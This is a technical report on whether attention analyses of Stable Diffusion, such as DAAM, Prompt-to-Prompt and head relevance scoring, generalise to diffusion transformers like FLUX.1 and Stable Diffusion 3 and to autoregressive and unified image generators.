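# Do mechanistic attention analyses of Stable Diffusion generalise to other diffusion architectures and multimodal generative models?

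## How do Stable Diffusion and other image generators bring words into a picture?

A text-to-image generator uses one or more neural networks to turn a written prompt into a picture. Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI and academic partners released in 2022, is among the most closely studied, largely because anyone can download its weights and examine how it turns a prompt into an image. Researchers have concentrated on its attention layers, where the image picks up information from the prompt. They have tried to determine which word shaped which part of a picture, and which layers control a style, an object or a fact about the world. Newer generators use the prompt in other ways, and whether the older results hold for them depends first on how those ways differ.

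### Denoising a compressed image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Training adds random noise to real pictures, and a network learns to predict that noise. Generation starts from pure noise. In each denoising step, the network estimates the noise and a sampling routine removes part of it, until a picture is left. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which set out the design behind Stable Diffusion, gave 25 to 1,000 steps as the usual range. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) used four steps for FLUX.1[schnell], a newer model built for speed.

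The diffusion process works on a compressed version of the picture rather than on its pixels. An autoencoder, trained separately beforehand, compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent image, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. At eight-fold compression per side, a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid. This design was meant to reduce computation, since training a strong pixel-based diffusion model at the time took 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics card. When Rombach and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same hardware, size and number of training steps, the eight-fold compressed version scored 38 points better on FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated pictures lie from those of real ones. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still finds that training directly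 on pixels converges substantially more slowly.

Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL denoise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through several levels of resolution and then expands it again. According to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026), the U-Net's convolutions extract local features, self-attention lets image positions exchange information across the whole picture, and cross-attention brings in the text.

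### Cross-attention

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a language model that splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one vector for each. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder has attention layers of its own, so a token's vector already reflects some of its neighbours: "car" comes out differently in "a red car" and "a blue car". The denoising network then learns by minimising

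$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

where z_t is the noisy latent at step t, ε the noise actually present, ε_θ the network's estimate of it, y the prompt and τ the text encoder. Nothing in this objective rewards a tidy correspondence between words and regions. The network learns to use words as far as they help to predict noise, and if readable word-to-region links appear, they are a by-product.

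Cross-attention makes the token vectors available to the image. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes these layers as sitting at several resolution levels of the U-Net, with image features as queries and the encoded prompt as keys and values. The formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A cross-attention layer computes a query vector for every image position, and a key vector and a value vector for every text token. It scores each pair of position and token by taking the dot product of the query and the key and dividing by √d, where d is the length of these vectors. For each image position, a softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

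Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and has its own matrices for computing keys and values. The same token therefore has a different key in every layer. The encoder's vector for that token stays the same across all layers and denoising steps, because the text affects the image but is not changed by it.

An attention map is a heat map of the weights between one prompt token and all image positions. Each head, layer and denoising step has its own map for each token, so a single picture labelled "the attention map for *dog*" is an average over a chosen set of these maps. DAAM, the best-known method for tracing words to regions in Stable Diffusion, builds its heat maps by pooling maps in this way.

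Words also influence the picture in ways that even an accurate attention map does not show. Samplers commonly run the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and then exaggerate the difference between the two noise estimates. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, lowered the FID of Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63 on MS-COCO captions (lower is better). Some models also use a pooled vector that summarises the whole prompt. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) feeds one to the U-Net alongside the token vectors that go through cross-attention. In FLUX.1, a pooled CLIP vector helps set the scale and shift of the activations in each block that has separate text and image streams.

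### The same scores under joint attention

Many newer models replace cross-attention with joint attention, in which text tokens and image patches form a single sequence and each can attend to all the others. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes the combined keys as K = [K_t; K_v], the text keys followed by the image keys. One softmax runs over all of them, so an attention weight on a text token now measures its share of attention among text and image tokens together, rather than among text tokens alone.

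Suppose an image patch scores three words of a prompt 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Cross-attention divides each exponential by that total, so the words get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a joint attention layer also includes four image patches that each score 2, each patch adds 7.39 and the total rises to 40.66. The words' weights then fall to about 0.18, 0.07 and 0.02, even though their scores are unchanged, because the weights are now shared with image tokens.

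| One patch, word scores 2, 1, 0 | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Four image patches together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | outside the softmax |
| Joint attention, image patches score 2 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Joint attention, image patches score 0 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

So a raw weight of 0.67 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one of 0.18 in FLUX.1 may reflect an equally good match. A subtler problem arises within a single picture. If the second and third rows described two patches of one picture, word 1 would score 2 at both, but its heat map would show one patch more than twice as bright as the other, only because the patches differ in how strongly they attend to the rest of the image.

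The obvious fix is to divide each word's weight by the words' combined share. In the second row that share is 0.27, and dividing by it gives back 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. But this discards information about how much the patch drew on the text overall. Joint attention provides that information and cross-attention doesn't, because cross-attention weights over the prompt add up to one at every patch, even a patch of empty sky that no word in the prompt refers to.

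In a real model the dilution is far stronger. At 512 × 512 pixels, FLUX.1 has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. If all scores were equal, each token would get 1/1,536 of the attention, and the text would get a third in total. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the model has 4,096 image positions, and the text's share under equal scores drops to a ninth. Raw weights are therefore hard to compare even within one model at two picture sizes.

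Attention weights also leave out the value vectors. If word 1's value vector is four times as long in the joint model, its weight of 0.18 adds slightly more to the patch than 0.67 did in the other model. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a token's attention contribution. This is calculated by multiplying the weight by the value vector, passing the result through the layer's output matrix, adding up the heads and taking the length of the resulting vector.

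### Five ways for text to enter

| Design | Examples | What encodes the prompt | How words reach the image | Does the image change the word vectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with cross-attention | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL; DeepFloyd IF (on pixels) | CLIP or OpenCLIP; T5 in DeepFloyd | Image positions look up words; softmax over words only | No |
| DiT with cross-attention | PixArt-α, SANA | T5; a small large language model | The same look-up, inside a transformer | No |
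| MM-DiT | Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5 | Joint attention; one softmax over words and patches | Yes |
| Autoregressive | Infinity | T5 | Each finer scale depends on the coarser ones and, by cross-attention, on the prompt | No |
| Unified | Janus-Pro, BAGEL | The model itself | The prompt precedes the image in one sequence | No, the prompt comes first |

Versions of Stable Diffusion differ in their text encoders, size and placement of attention. According to Podell and colleagues, version 2.1 keeps the block layout of 1.5 and nearly its size (865 million parameters in the U-Net against 860 million) but replaces CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of it with longer token vectors. SDXL has 2.6 billion parameters and combines the outputs of two text encoders. Version 1.5 has one transformer block at each of four resolution levels, while SDXL has none at the finest of its three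 levels, two at the next and ten at the coarsest. A finding such as "layer 7 controls style" in one therefore has no obvious counterpart in the other. DeepFloyd IF, a 2023 model, also uses a U-Net with cross-attention but denoises pixels instead of a latent image, so it is useful for checking whether a result depends on the autoencoder.

A diffusion transformer (DiT) replaces the U-Net with a transformer, which cuts the latent image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *PIXART-α* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds cross-attention layers to this network and uses the language model T5 as its text encoder. SANA instead uses one of the smaller large language models. It also compresses images 32-fold per side, so a picture 1,024 pixels wide has a latent only 32 positions wide, and any attention map over it is correspondingly coarse. Methods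 developed for Stable Diffusion are relatively easy to bring over to these two models because, although the backbone is new, words still arrive as fixed vectors and the softmax is taken over them alone.

The multimodal diffusion transformer, or MM-DiT, changes both of those things. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024) introduced it with Stable Diffusion 3, arguing that a fixed text representation fed in by cross-attention is not ideal. Text and image have separate weights, in effect a transformer each, and join their sequences only for the attention operation. Attention updates the text vectors as well as the image vectors, and the updated vectors pass to the next layer. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral et al., 2025) identifies this updating of the prompt as a difference from U-Nets. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission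 in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that the text vectors carry information about the current state of the picture. By the middle of the network, the token "dog" may hold information about the dog that the model is generating, and a heat map for that token no longer shows where the image attended to a fixed word.

It is not entirely clear how much of the gain comes from joint attention itself. Esser and colleagues trained several designs on the same collection of captioned images. A plain DiT that put text and image in one sequence with shared weights did worse than a version with cross-attention. The joint design did better only when text and image had separate weights. Stable Diffusion 3 also differs from its predecessors in much besides attention. It learns a straight path from noise to image (a rectified flow), and half of its training captions come from a vision-language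 model. The change of captions alone raised the same architecture's score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, from 43.27 to 49.78 per cent. Comparing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Stable Diffusion 3 therefore does not isolate the effect of replacing cross-attention with joint attention.

The term "MM-DiT" covers several layouts. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, begins with 19 double-stream blocks of the kind just described, followed by 38 single-stream blocks that use the same weights for words and patches. Two thirds of its blocks therefore lack separate weights for the two. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 blocks, all double-stream, and 13 of them contain an extra attention layer for the image alone. The scheme also extends easily to further inputs. FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model, places the tokens of a reference picture in the same sequence. *Unified Safe In-context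 Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) counts nine streams of information in this arrangement, one for each ordered pair of text, reference and output.

Autoregressive generators predict an image piece by piece, each piece from those before it, instead of denoising it. ByteDance's Infinity predicts one scale at a time. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it with 13 scales, from a single token for the whole canvas to fine detail. A coarse or fine scale is the nearest equivalent to an early or late denoising step in Stable Diffusion, but a denoising step revises the entire picture, whereas a finished scale stays fixed and every later one builds on it.

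Unified multimodal models both interpret and generate images, but they use different mechanisms. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas and colleagues, 2026) compares several. Janus-Pro, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has separate visual pathways for understanding and generation. BAGEL learned from sequences that interleave text and images, and it generates images by denoising. Show-o predicts text token by token but fills in masked image tokens, and BLIP3-o attaches a diffusion model to a language model. In Janus-Pro, the prompt comes first in the sequence and the image tokens follow. Each image token attends to the words and to earlier image tokens through a shared softmax, as in an MM-DiT. The words cannot attend to the image tokens, so, as in a U-Net, the image never alters how the words are represented. Janus-Pro therefore makes only the first of the two changes that separate an MM-DiT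 from a U-Net.

### Which designs are current

The MM-DiT is the standard design among open models in 2026. *TIDE* (2026) reports that most state-of-the-art generators use it, whereas earlier text-to-image DiTs mainly relied on cross-attention, and names Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image as leading models with a transformer backbone. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, from November, also treats U-Nets as the previous generation. Autoregressive and unified models are a second active line of work, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers eight open unified models. Researchers have also returned to pixel-space diffusion, although Shirvani's technical history, *Image Generation Models* (2026), still presents the move from pixels to latents as the main course of development.

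Interpretability research has lagged behind this shift. Helbling and colleagues observed in 2025 that work on explaining text-to-image models had mostly dealt with U-Nets. There is little to say about closed commercial systems, because attention analysis is impossible without access to the weights or activations. Podell and colleagues complained in 2023 that the opacity of such models kept outsiders from properly assessing them.

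### Method, finding and mechanism

"Does it generalise?" can mean three things, and the answers need not agree.

Method transfer means that a technique works on a new model. Zarei and colleagues used attention contributions to find the blocks in PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX where a concept's tokens contributed most. To confirm the choice, they gave those blocks a prompt without the concept, which suppressed it in the picture. The procedure worked on all three models, but the blocks it found differed. Knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-α.

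A finding transfers when the same pattern appears in another model. Mazur and colleagues found that computation in FLUX.1[schnell] depends mostly on the prompt in early denoising steps and mostly on the emerging image in later ones. They saw the same shift in a sister model, FLUX.1[dev], and a shift in the same direction in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Mechanism transfer means that the same causal process produces the pattern in both models, for example if the word "red" colours a car by the same route in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1. Matching heat maps cannot establish this, because information in an MM-DiT can also pass from one patch into a word's vector and from there to another patch, a route that cross-attention models lack. Distinguishing the routes requires an intervention, a deliberate change to part of the computation with the random seed and settings held fixed. Mazur and colleagues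 provide a partial example. They adjusted internal features that their analysis linked to a colour prior, the tendency to give an object its usual colour whatever the prompt asks for. The result held up in two other models, FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, although in the latter only the direction of the effect matched, and a vision-language model was the only judge of the pictures from both. All three models are MM-DiTs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a U-Net handles colour in the same way.

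## What has attention analysis found in Stable Diffusion?

Most attention analyses of Stable Diffusion build on an observation first made in Imagen, a text-to-image system whose weights Google did not release. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) wanted to edit Imagen's pictures by editing the prompts. Changing the words was not enough, because when they replaced "lemon cake" with "pumpkin cake" and kept the same random seed, Imagen drew a cake with a completely different geometry.

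### Attention maps and layout

To fix this, they ran the lemon cake and pumpkin cake prompts side by side from the same starting noise. At each denoising step, they copied the attention maps from the lemon run into the pumpkin run but kept the pumpkin run's value vectors. Each image position therefore gave the words the same weights as in the lemon run, but "pumpkin" supplied the content in place of "lemon". This produced a pumpkin cake with the lemon cake's layout, and some lemons in the background became pumpkins.

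Because this is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a heat map. Hertz and colleagues also applied it to single words. Copying only the maps for "butterfly" kept the butterfly and let the rest of the picture change, and scaling the maps for "snowy" changed the amount of snow on a mountain. The composition formed in the early denoising steps, so copying the maps for only part of the run gave the new object some freedom to take its own shape, whereas copying them at every step made a car come out as a bicycle.

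Unlike Stable Diffusion, Imagen denoises a 64 × 64 image instead of a compressed latent, enlarges it with two further models, and uses T5 as its text encoder. Some of its attention layers are hybrids that append the text's keys and values to those of the image and take one softmax over both. Joint attention does the same, but in Imagen the text vectors stay fixed. Hertz and colleagues altered only the text part of the hybrid maps and treated these layers as cross-attention. Their result is therefore mildly encouraging for models with a shared softmax, but only indirect evidence about Stable Diffusion.

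Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, tried the swap in Stable Diffusion and reached a different conclusion. When they replaced the cross-attention maps in all layers, a dog did not turn completely into a rabbit and a black car did not turn coral. The edits worked when they did not replace those maps. Layout depended on self-attention. Copying the self-attention maps in layers 4 to 14 preserved the original picture's structure and still allowed the edit. Copying them in every layer also preserved the structure but blocked the edit.

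To find out why, Liu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from an attention map alone which of ten animals or ten colours the prompt named. They published accuracies for five animals and five colours, which are averaged below.

| Map given to the classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention map of the animal word | 95% |
| Cross-attention map of the colour word | 84% |
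| Cross-attention map of "car" in "a red car", "a green car" and so on | 43% |
| Cross-attention map of "a" in the same prompts | 10% |
| Self-attention map, animal prompts | 50% |
| Self-attention map, colour prompts | 10% |
| Guessing among ten categories | 10% |

Copying a cross-attention map thus copies information about the old object as well as its position. A classifier can often identify a car's colour even from the map for "car", because the text encoder has already mixed the colour into the vector for that word. A classifier's success shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. A classifier might also identify an animal from its outline alone. Colour is more convincing evidence, since a red car and a green car can have the same outline.

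The two teams disagree less than it first appears, because Hertz and colleagues had already found that too much copying preserves the old object. They still disagree about whether layout control needs cross-attention maps at all. The best-known finding in this field therefore did not carry over cleanly, even between two U-Nets. The models differ in their text encoders, their attention layers, and whether they work on pixels or latents, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

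### How DAAM maps words to regions

Hertz and colleagues averaged their maps only to illustrate them. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) built on the same idea to develop a general method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), for finding which parts of a Stable Diffusion image each word influenced most. They rejected the two usual approaches to attribution because computing gradients would need a backward pass for every pixel across all denoising steps, and perturbing the input even slightly produced significantly different images in pilot experiments.

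DAAM has four steps:

1. Generate a picture and record the cross-attention weight between each word and each image position, in every head, layer and denoising step.
2. Enlarge all of these maps to the size of the picture by bicubic interpolation, since the deeper layers of the U-Net have coarser maps.
3. Add up the enlarged maps for each word.
4. To get a region with a definite edge, keep only the pixels whose total reaches a set fraction of that word's highest total.

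In symbols, with F̃ for an enlarged map, the heat map for word k at pixel (x, y) is

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{\text{steps}}\;\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{\text{heads}} \tilde{F}_k[x,y]$$

and the pixel belongs to the word's region if

$$D_k[x,y] \ge \tau \cdot \max_{i,j} D_k[i,j]$$

where τ is the chosen fraction. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads, a run of 50 steps adds up 6,400 maps per word.

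A DAAM map weights all heads equally and doesn't use the value vectors. The threshold is relative to each word's own maximum, so every word gets a region, even if nothing in the picture corresponds to it.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on the base version of Stable Diffusion 2.0, with 30 denoising steps. They used 100 prompt-image pairs with captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For another 100, they randomly swapped nouns between captions to create scenes unlikely to be in the training data. Two annotators outlined by hand the region for every countable noun depicted in the images. The scores below are mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Some of the comparison systems can recognize only COCO's 80 object categories, so there are separate scores for those categories and for all nouns.

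| Method | COCO captions, 80 categories | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 categories | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO, trained without labels | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.3 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.5 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 52.5 |
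| Mask2Former, trained on COCO outlines | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines and phrases | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |

At the two better thresholds, DAAM scores between 58 and 65. That is strong for a by-product of noise prediction, and the scores are almost as high on the odd scenes as on the ordinary ones. Summing over only some of the layers or steps made the regions less accurate. DAAM has an advantage over STEGO because the prompt supplies the nouns to locate. It also scores higher on images the model has just generated than on real COCO photographs, for which *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of about 35.

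Annotators outlined only the nouns that they could see, so the test's scores don't cover the attention maps of words that the model failed to draw. This gap matters for later comparisons.

Many words have no clear outline in an image. It is unclear, for example, whether "running" covers only a runner's legs or the swinging arms too. Tang and colleagues therefore sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech and asked three people per example to rate how well the highlighted area reflected the word. They dropped every example that any rater found too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good" or slightly above it, and maps for numerals and adverbs were nearer to "fair". Tang and colleagues present this only as a check of plausibility, and concede that the map for "quickly" might explain "running"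 just as well.

### Overlapping words, missing objects and stray adjectives

Tang and colleagues used each word's attention map to compare grammar with layout. They generated pictures from 1,000 COCO captions and measured how much the maps overlapped for about 8,000 pairs of grammatically linked words. The maps for verbs tended to cover those for their grammatical objects. On average, 76 per cent of the object's region lay inside the verb's region, but only 46 per cent of the verb's region lay inside the object's. The maps for two expressions referring to the same thing overlapped most, with a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 67 per cent.

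Even unrelated words overlapped by 48, so DAAM regions are much looser than the tidy examples suggest. An overlap of 50 between two words in another model would mean little without a similar baseline for unrelated words.

When asked for "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion often draws only one of the animals, and such failures are more common when the attention maps of the two nouns overlap heavily. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts that each named two objects. About half paired cohyponyms (members of the same category, such as two vehicles or two wild animals). Both objects appeared in 52 per cent of the pictures for cohyponyms and in 61 per cent of the others. The overlap between the two nouns' maps was 46.7 for cohyponyms and 22.9 for other pairs. The model got 72 to 78 per cent of the pictures right when overlap was low, but only 10 to 36 per cent when it was high.

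Overlapping attention could make objects disappear, but a missing object could equally cause the overlap. If the model has drawn a giraffe and no zebra, the attention maps for the two words will overlap because no other part of the image matches "zebra" better than the giraffe does. DAAM adds up attention across all denoising steps, so it can't show which came first.

Tang and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that the region for an adjective, such as "blue" in "blue teapot", spreads well beyond the object it describes. While 78 per cent of the noun's region lay inside the adjective's, only 62 per cent of the adjective's region lay inside the noun's. To see how this affected the picture, they varied the adjective in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". They kept the layout fixed by reusing all the cross-attention maps from the first picture, relying on the result from Imagen. When they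 made the shovel metallic, the shed turned grey, and when they made it wooden, the shed turned wooden too.

They interpret this as entanglement between an object and its scene. But broad attention can't be the whole explanation. The maps were the same for every adjective, so the change to the shed must have come through the value vectors. Because "metallic" comes before "shovel" and "shed" in the prompt, the text encoder had altered the vectors for those words too. The shed may have turned grey because its vector carried some of the meaning of "metallic", in which case the encoder is partly responsible.

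### What individual heads respond to

DAAM adds up all heads as if they had the same function. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested whether heads differ in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, a paper for the ICLR 2025 conference. This is a finer question than which layers control styles, objects and facts. Working mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they chose 34 visual concepts, such as colour, material and animals, with ten example words for each. They then generated 2,100 images from other prompts. At every generation step, they computed each head's keys for one word from every concept, found which of the 34 words best matched the image positions on average, and gave that word's concept a point for that head.

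Each head goes through 105,000 comparisons, one for each of the 50 steps in each of 2,100 pictures. A concept's points across all 128 heads, once scaled, form its head relevance vector. Computing a separate vector for each denoising step made little difference, because the vectors grouped by concept rather than by step.

A score like this is only a correlation, so Park and colleagues intervened on the heads. They multiplied each head's maps for the prompt's words by −2, which reverses and doubles those words' contribution, working through the heads in order of relevance. In a picture of a copper object, the copper disappeared after they altered the 11 heads most relevant to material. When they started from the least relevant heads, the copper remained visible until they had altered 71. The similarity between pictures and concept words fell in the same pattern for the other concepts they plotted.

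Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, such as lavender flowers when the prompt refers to the colour, or fruit when it refers to the company Apple. Park and colleagues used the vectors to strengthen the heads for the intended concept and weaken those for the unwanted one. Across ten such prompts with ten seeds each, human judges found that the rate of these errors fell from 63.0 to 15.9 per cent.

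Park and colleagues repeated the weakening test on SDXL, which has about 1,300 cross-attention heads. A sofa disappeared after they weakened the 211 most relevant heads, but when they started with the least relevant, it lasted until they had weakened 711. The method and the finding therefore transferred to a U-Net about three times as large, but they had to compute new scores for its heads. Their method also relies on the word vectors in cross-attention not depending on the image, which makes it possible to compute a head's key for any word, even one missing from the prompt. In an MM-DiT, a word's vector changes from layer to layer along with the image, so the key for an absent word has no obvious definition.

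The same team then applied its scores to DAAM. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) averaged the maps from only the heads most relevant to animals and compared the result with the average over all heads. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 100 pictures from prompts of the form "photo of a bear", and treated the regions marked by Grounded-SAM, an automatic segmentation system, as the true ones. The table gives each variant's mIoU, from 0 to 100, at its best threshold.

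| Heads included | mIoU |
|---|---|
| 20 most relevant to animals | 74.4 |
| 30 most relevant | 77.7 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.7 |
| All 128 (DAAM) | 75.4 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.5 |

The improvement over DAAM is about two points and depends on how many heads are included. Park and colleagues chose 30 heads using the same images as in the comparison, so the gain might be smaller on new images. The last row of the table shows that the heads least connected to animals still locate the animal fairly well.

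Selective averaging may be more useful for separating the meanings of an ambiguous word, though only one example suggests this. Given a prompt about a mouse and other office objects on a desk, the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. The map for "mouse" from the animal heads highlighted only the rodent, the map from the electronics heads highlighted only the device, and DAAM highlighted both. Park and colleagues expect selective averaging to work in other text-to-image models, but they have tried it only on version 1.4 and measured its results only for animals.

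### What heads write into the image

An attention map shows where a word's information goes and leaves open what the information is. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, studied this other half of cross-attention. They write the vector that a head adds to the image as

$$\Delta z = A(z,c)\; c\, W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

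Here c holds the text vectors, and A is the attention map, which depends on both the image z and the text. W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices and determines what each token contributes wherever the image attends to that token. W_OV is the same for every prompt and denoising step, so researchers can analyse it without generating an image.

Bae and colleagues split each head's matrix into components by singular value decomposition:

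$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each component responds to one direction u_i in the text vectors and adds a matching direction v_i to the image features, with strength σ_i. To find the components behind a concept, they compared pairs of prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". After averaging the token vectors of each prompt into one vector, they scored every component by how much its response changed:

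$$\sigma_i\left(\langle \bar{c}_{\text{concept}}, u_i\rangle - \langle \bar{c}_{\text{base}}, u_i\rangle\right)$$

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, removing the top 15 to 20 per cent of components for a concept eliminated that concept from the picture, while removing more than 30 per cent could spoil the whole picture. Pictures generated with only the selected components contained patterns of the painter's style without a scene for Van Gogh, and glowing outlines for neon light. For nudity they contained complete human figures, so content may not separate from its context as neatly as style does. The components for Van Gogh and Monet partly overlapped.

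The quantitative test used version 1.4 and prompts that other researchers had designed to elicit nude images. Bae and colleagues removed the top 20 per cent of nudity-related components and counted how often a detector still found nudity. The rate fell from 97.9 to 41.1 per cent on the hardest set of prompts, and from 25.0 to 4.2 per cent on a milder one. Several existing methods for removing concepts did better on the hardest set. The components clearly have a causal role, but 41 per cent of the hardest prompts still produced nudity, so the concept must also reach the image by other routes. Averaging the token vectors also hides which token carried the concept.

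### Why deleting a word is an imperfect test

Another way to check an attention map is to remove the word from the prompt and see what changes. Maliha and Hougen combine this with head-level analysis of Stable Diffusion's U-Net in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions* (ACL *Findings*, 2026). They record cross-attention throughout denoising and map it for each token. Then they remove one word at a time and regenerate the image with the same seed. For each head, a "spike score" measures how much the distribution of contributions across tokens shifts between the two runs. They report systematic patterns of grounding, drift in meaning and specialised heads across denoising steps.

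Maliha and Hougen use these word removals to establish that the maps are causally faithful. The removals show how a word affects the system as a whole, but they are less suited to showing what the attention to that word does, because deleting a word changes much more than the attention to it.

*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that CLIP, the text encoder, lets each token draw on the tokens before it and does not mask the padding that follows a short prompt. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" therefore contains some information about "cat", which *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) links to mix-ups between objects. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so if someone deletes "red" from "a red car in the snow", only the start marker and "a" keep their vectors. The other 75 vectors change because "car" no longer carries information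 about "red", the later words have moved up by one, and the end marker and padding follow a different sentence. A head's attention could therefore shift noticeably even if it had given no weight to "red".

The end marker is particularly important because it comes after all the words and can absorb the meaning of the whole prompt. *Padding Tone* (2025) compared pictures generated from full prompts with pictures generated from the end marker alone, using CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches its prompt. In Stable Diffusion 2, the end marker alone scored 0.31 and the full prompt scored 0.33. In SDXL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34. *STEDiff* (2026) also found that a single end marker is enough to produce a similar image. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) combined the words of one prompt with the end markers of another and found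 that the end markers dominated, especially in the overall shape of the picture. An accurate attention map for the word "dog" can therefore miss much of how the prompt produced the dog in the image.

According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads prompts with copies of the end marker, which come out of the encoder nearly identical to it. Version 2.1 pads with an exclamation mark, whose vectors are distinct. The same deletion may therefore affect the two models differently, apart from any difference in their attention layers.

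Each denoising step starts from the result of the one before, so a small early difference can grow into a different composition, as Hertz and colleagues saw with their cakes. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) notes the same instability, which obscures the link between a token's relevance and the change in the image. Fixing the seed only ensures that the runs with and without the word start from the same noise. After the first step, the heads receive different images in the two runs, so a spike in a late step may reflect the changed image more than the missing word.

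Deleting a word can also mislead by changing too little. Kong and colleagues worked backwards from real photographs to the noise that would generate them in Stable Diffusion 2.1, then ran the model forward with a word left out. In a picture of a woman in hospital, leaving out "bed" had no effect, because the rest of the prompt already implied one. They found such cases even where the word's attention map highlighted the object. This limits how well attention maps can predict the effect of an edit. The attention to "bed" may still have contributed to the original image, since other words may have taken over its role only after it was removed.

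*Follow the Flow* intervenes more cleanly by masking single tokens at the encoder's output, which leaves the remaining vectors unchanged.

With this technique, *Follow the Flow* (2025) finds that one or two tokens often carry the meaning of a word or phrase, and that information passes between separate items of a prompt in 11 per cent of cases. Masking doesn't stop the image from developing differently between runs. To control for this, one can compare the runs at the first denoising step, where both start from the same noise, or fix the layout by copying attention maps.

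### Claims that a transfer study would test

1. **Attention maps control layout.** Copying the maps from one prompt's run into another's preserves the composition. The evidence comes from Imagen, and in Stable Diffusion self-attention maps did this better than cross-attention maps.
2. **A word's summed map marks its object.** DAAM reached an mIoU of 58 to 65 on Stable Diffusion 2.0 at its better thresholds, for nouns that were visible in the picture.
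3. **Overlapping maps go with missing objects.** This is a correlation in Stable Diffusion 2.0, and its direction is open.
4. **Adjectives spread beyond their nouns.** Tang and colleagues saw this in Stable Diffusion 2.0, in the maps and in the pictures, though the text encoder may account for part of it.
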